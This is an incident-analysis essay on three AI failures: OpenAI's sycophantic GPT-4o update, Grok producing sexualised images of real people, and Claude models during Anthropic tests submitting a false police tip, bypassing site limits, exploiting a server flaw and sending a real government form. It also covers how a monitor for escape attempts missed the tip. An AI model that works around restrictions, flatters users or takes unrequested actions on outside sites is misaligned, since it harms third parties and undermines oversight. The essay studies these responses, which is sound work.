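|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Test results were good and trial users liked the update, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off | Approved the release |
| 24–25 April | The same | Released the update to all users |
| 26–27 April | By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs showed that the model was not behaving as intended | Watched for two days, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night |
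| 28–29 April | The new instructions could remove much of the harm, but not all of it | Rolled back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | The previous version was handling GPT-4o traffic again | Published a detailed account |

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experts talk to the model, tested its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The safety tests could stop a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

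The expert testers' concerns were also vague. Some worried more about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' feeling that something was off against figures showing that users liked the update. It trusted the figures and later called this the wrong decision.

Those figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also uses these ratings as one measure in its A/B tests, so a model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

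A prepared rule might have given the testers more influence. For example, if two testers independently felt something was wrong, the release could wait until someone had turned their concern into a test. OpenAI could have described 200 foolish plans to the old and new versions and counted how many each one praised. If the old version praised 10 and the new one 40, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. This test is easy to design in hindsight, but testers worried about tone might have designed a different one and found nothing.

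The rule, which would have stopped any release that testers doubted, could also have caused many false alarms. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't include how often testers doubted the harmless ones. If they doubted every update, the rule would have stopped all five.

### How OpenAI checked the fix

Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it sensibly responded in two stages. It first changed the instructions, which was quick but only a partial remedy, and then rolled back the update. The rollback was a more complete remedy, but OpenAI spread it over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Rolling back also lost the update's intended improvements, which included better use of memory and more recent data.

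If a trigger had led OpenAI to start the rollback on Saturday morning, it might have finished on Sunday instead of Tuesday. However, OpenAI had less evidence on Saturday, and some of the complaints might have been ordinary dislike of a new style. Changing the instructions that day would have been easier to justify than starting a rollback, because OpenAI could have undone the change quickly if the complaints were unfounded.

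The one clear end state OpenAI published was that the previous version was handling GPT-4o traffic again. This confirms the rollback but doesn't show how much sycophancy remained, because OpenAI's account includes no measurements from before and after either stage. Returning to a version people had already used was more reassuring than releasing a new fix would have been, but that version may have had a milder form of the same fault. The 200 foolish plans would have been useful here too, because OpenAI could have rerun them on Monday morning to see whether the new instructions were working.

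OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release if testers judged that the model had problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The software developer Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good review of a service outage.

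These changes address the main reason the testers' concerns did not stop the release. But OpenAI did not specify how serious a concern must be to stop a release, or who decides when testers and user ratings disagree. A tester with a vague concern may therefore still have to argue against a release despite favourable ratings, though with a better chance of succeeding than in April 2025.

### X's restrictions on Grok's images

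Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, thousands of users had it make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group AI Forensics of about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Their flowchart classified the case as "escalate".

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. This could reduce how many people made such images and make offenders easier to identify, since subscribers provide payment details. But subscribers could still make the images, as could people using Grok's separate app and website.

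On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on the network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The new restriction was better aimed than the first because it targeted the harmful use itself. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, its public account produced fewer such images, but the chatbot still made some when they asked for them directly.

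Neither announcement set a rate that the images had to fall below, or a deadline for X to take a stronger step if they didn't. A useful success criterion would have been that a large sample of requests, made by outsiders through the network, the app and the website, produced no sexualised images of real people. Even if the subscriber limit had cut the peak rate by 90%, Grok would still have produced about 16,000 images a day, or 80,000 in the five days between the two announcements.

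A decision structure prepared beforehand would probably have favoured switching off all editing of photos of people on the first day, then restoring it in stages once a filter had passed outside tests. This would have inconvenienced people who wanted harmless edits, but it would not have interrupted any clinic's supplies, and the people in the images could not undo their publication. It is hard to see a good argument for leaving the feature on while building the filter.

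Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. The Grok images were unusual because many appeared in public posts, which outsiders could count. That count would miss any images that users made privately, so a drop in it could mean either that the activity had stopped or that it had moved out of public view.

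### The false police tip

Anthropic's incidents began in its own tests and internal work but affected organisations not involved in either. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude filled in the page's form as if it were a witness who had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page.

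Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. Anthropic thought Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. An investigator who received the tip could not have known that.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude sends the tip at 11:27 p.m. |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing records of its models' test sessions and stops all cybersecurity tests the same day |
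| 30 July and 9 September | Anthropic publishes reports on cybersecurity incidents from those tests |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip, ends the process that produced it and adds a check to future tests |
| 7 October | Anthropic informs the police |
| 9 October | The police and then Anthropic make the incident public |

The police found the tip in their records after Anthropic contacted them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The tip was labeled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Officials did not explain the label. Anthropic had no control over that safeguard, so from its point of view the good outcome was partly luck.

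Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions will probably always have gaps when a model visits random websites. It would have been safer to let Claude read any page but use technical controls to stop it from sending anything.

An instruction alone would not have been enough. In another case, Anthropic told the same model to fill in a form but stop before the final step, and the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

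Repeated testing can also make rare behaviour likely to occur at least once. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find unusual behaviour. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing a real website on each attempt, the chance of at least one misuse in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. Finding such behaviour is useful for researchers, but when tests run on the live internet, the misuse affects other people's websites.

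### Seventy-two days to find it and nine to report it

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By the police's dates, the delay was 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only about eight days, so most of the possible improvement was in detection.

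Anthropic began its review in July, five days after the tip was sent. It started with cybersecurity tests, in some of which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, and only later extended the review to tests such as web searches. Starting with the more serious cases was reasonable, but if Anthropic had also searched its other test records for forms sent to outside websites, it might have found the tip two months earlier. If it had automatically recorded every submission and had a person check the record each day, it might have found the tip by 20 July.

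Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects when a model aggressively tries to probe or escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The false tip probably would not have set off this monitor, because Anthropic had given Claude internet access and Claude was using an ordinary form.

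Anthropic's nine-day delay in telling the police is harder to justify. ITmedia reports that Anthropic notified them on 8 October, after finishing technical checks, but the police say that it notified them on 7 October and met them the next day. Anthropic did not need a full explanation before giving a first warning. It could have told the police on 28 September that one of its models appeared to have sent a false tip on 18 July, and promised details later. If the tip had reached an investigator, the delay could have caused more work on a false lead.

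A prepared response could have separated the warning from the investigation and set a one-day limit for the warning. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US government officials said on 9 October they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models.

### Suspending internet access

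The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or access control, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. An unreleased model sent a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude, unable to complete a task as given, works around a restriction instead of stopping. Many of the tasks were unclear or impossible.

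Anthropic could have tightened its instructions, blocked form submissions or disconnected its tests from the internet. It had already suspended internet access for some high-risk tests and all its cybersecurity tests, and in October it extended the suspension to all internal evaluations. It also dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted some of Claude's internet tools.

A broad suspension was a good choice because nobody yet knew what other unwanted actions the test records might contain. It also did little harm outside Anthropic, which lost some ability to measure how its models behave on real websites, because customers could keep using Claude. But this meant the suspension did not protect outsiders from similar behaviour by the models customers use. Search Engine Journal points out that the report announced no change to web access in customer products and did not measure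 how often agents act this way elsewhere.

Anthropic said publicly that the suspension of access would last until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably caught such behaviour. It had tested the measures by replaying the reported cases, and they blocked every one. The US practices published a week later recommend the same kind of test.

"Reliably" still has to be defined with a number. If Anthropic had replayed 20 independent cases and its measures had blocked them all, the measures could still miss about 14% of such cases, by the calculation used for the purchasing agent's clean sessions. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because engineers who already know the cases can design measures to fit them. A better test would use several hundred new cases written by people who had not designed the measures.

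Anthropic would also need to set a decision point for restoring access, name the person who would decide, and plan a small first stage. It could begin with tests that only read web pages, then allow tests that submit forms on websites whose owners had agreed to take part. If a monitor failed or a test submitted even one form to any other site, Anthropic could suspend access again immediately.

### Details the companies left out

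Anthropic withheld the names of most affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't check most of the cases. The Philadelphia police could confirm from their own records that the tip had arrived and gone to spam. They published their statement before Anthropic's report. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* quotes them as saying they did so for "full government transparency and accountability". For the unnamed organisations, the public has to rely largely on Anthropic's judgement that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

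Anthropic plans to disclose more cases as it examines more records, so a rising count might mean only that it was searching harder. A company that never looked could appear safer because it would have nothing to report. The number of disclosed incidents is therefore a poor way to rank developers.

The accounts also leave out most of the options the companies rejected. OpenAI, for instance, does not mention whether anyone proposed a rollback on the Saturday after the release. If someone did, and others rejected it for a good reason, the delay looks more defensible than if nobody had raised the idea. Responders could preserve this information by writing down, at each decision, what they know, which options they have rejected and what observation would change their minds. Later readers could then judge the decision by what people knew at the time, even if the published notes omitted customers'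 names.
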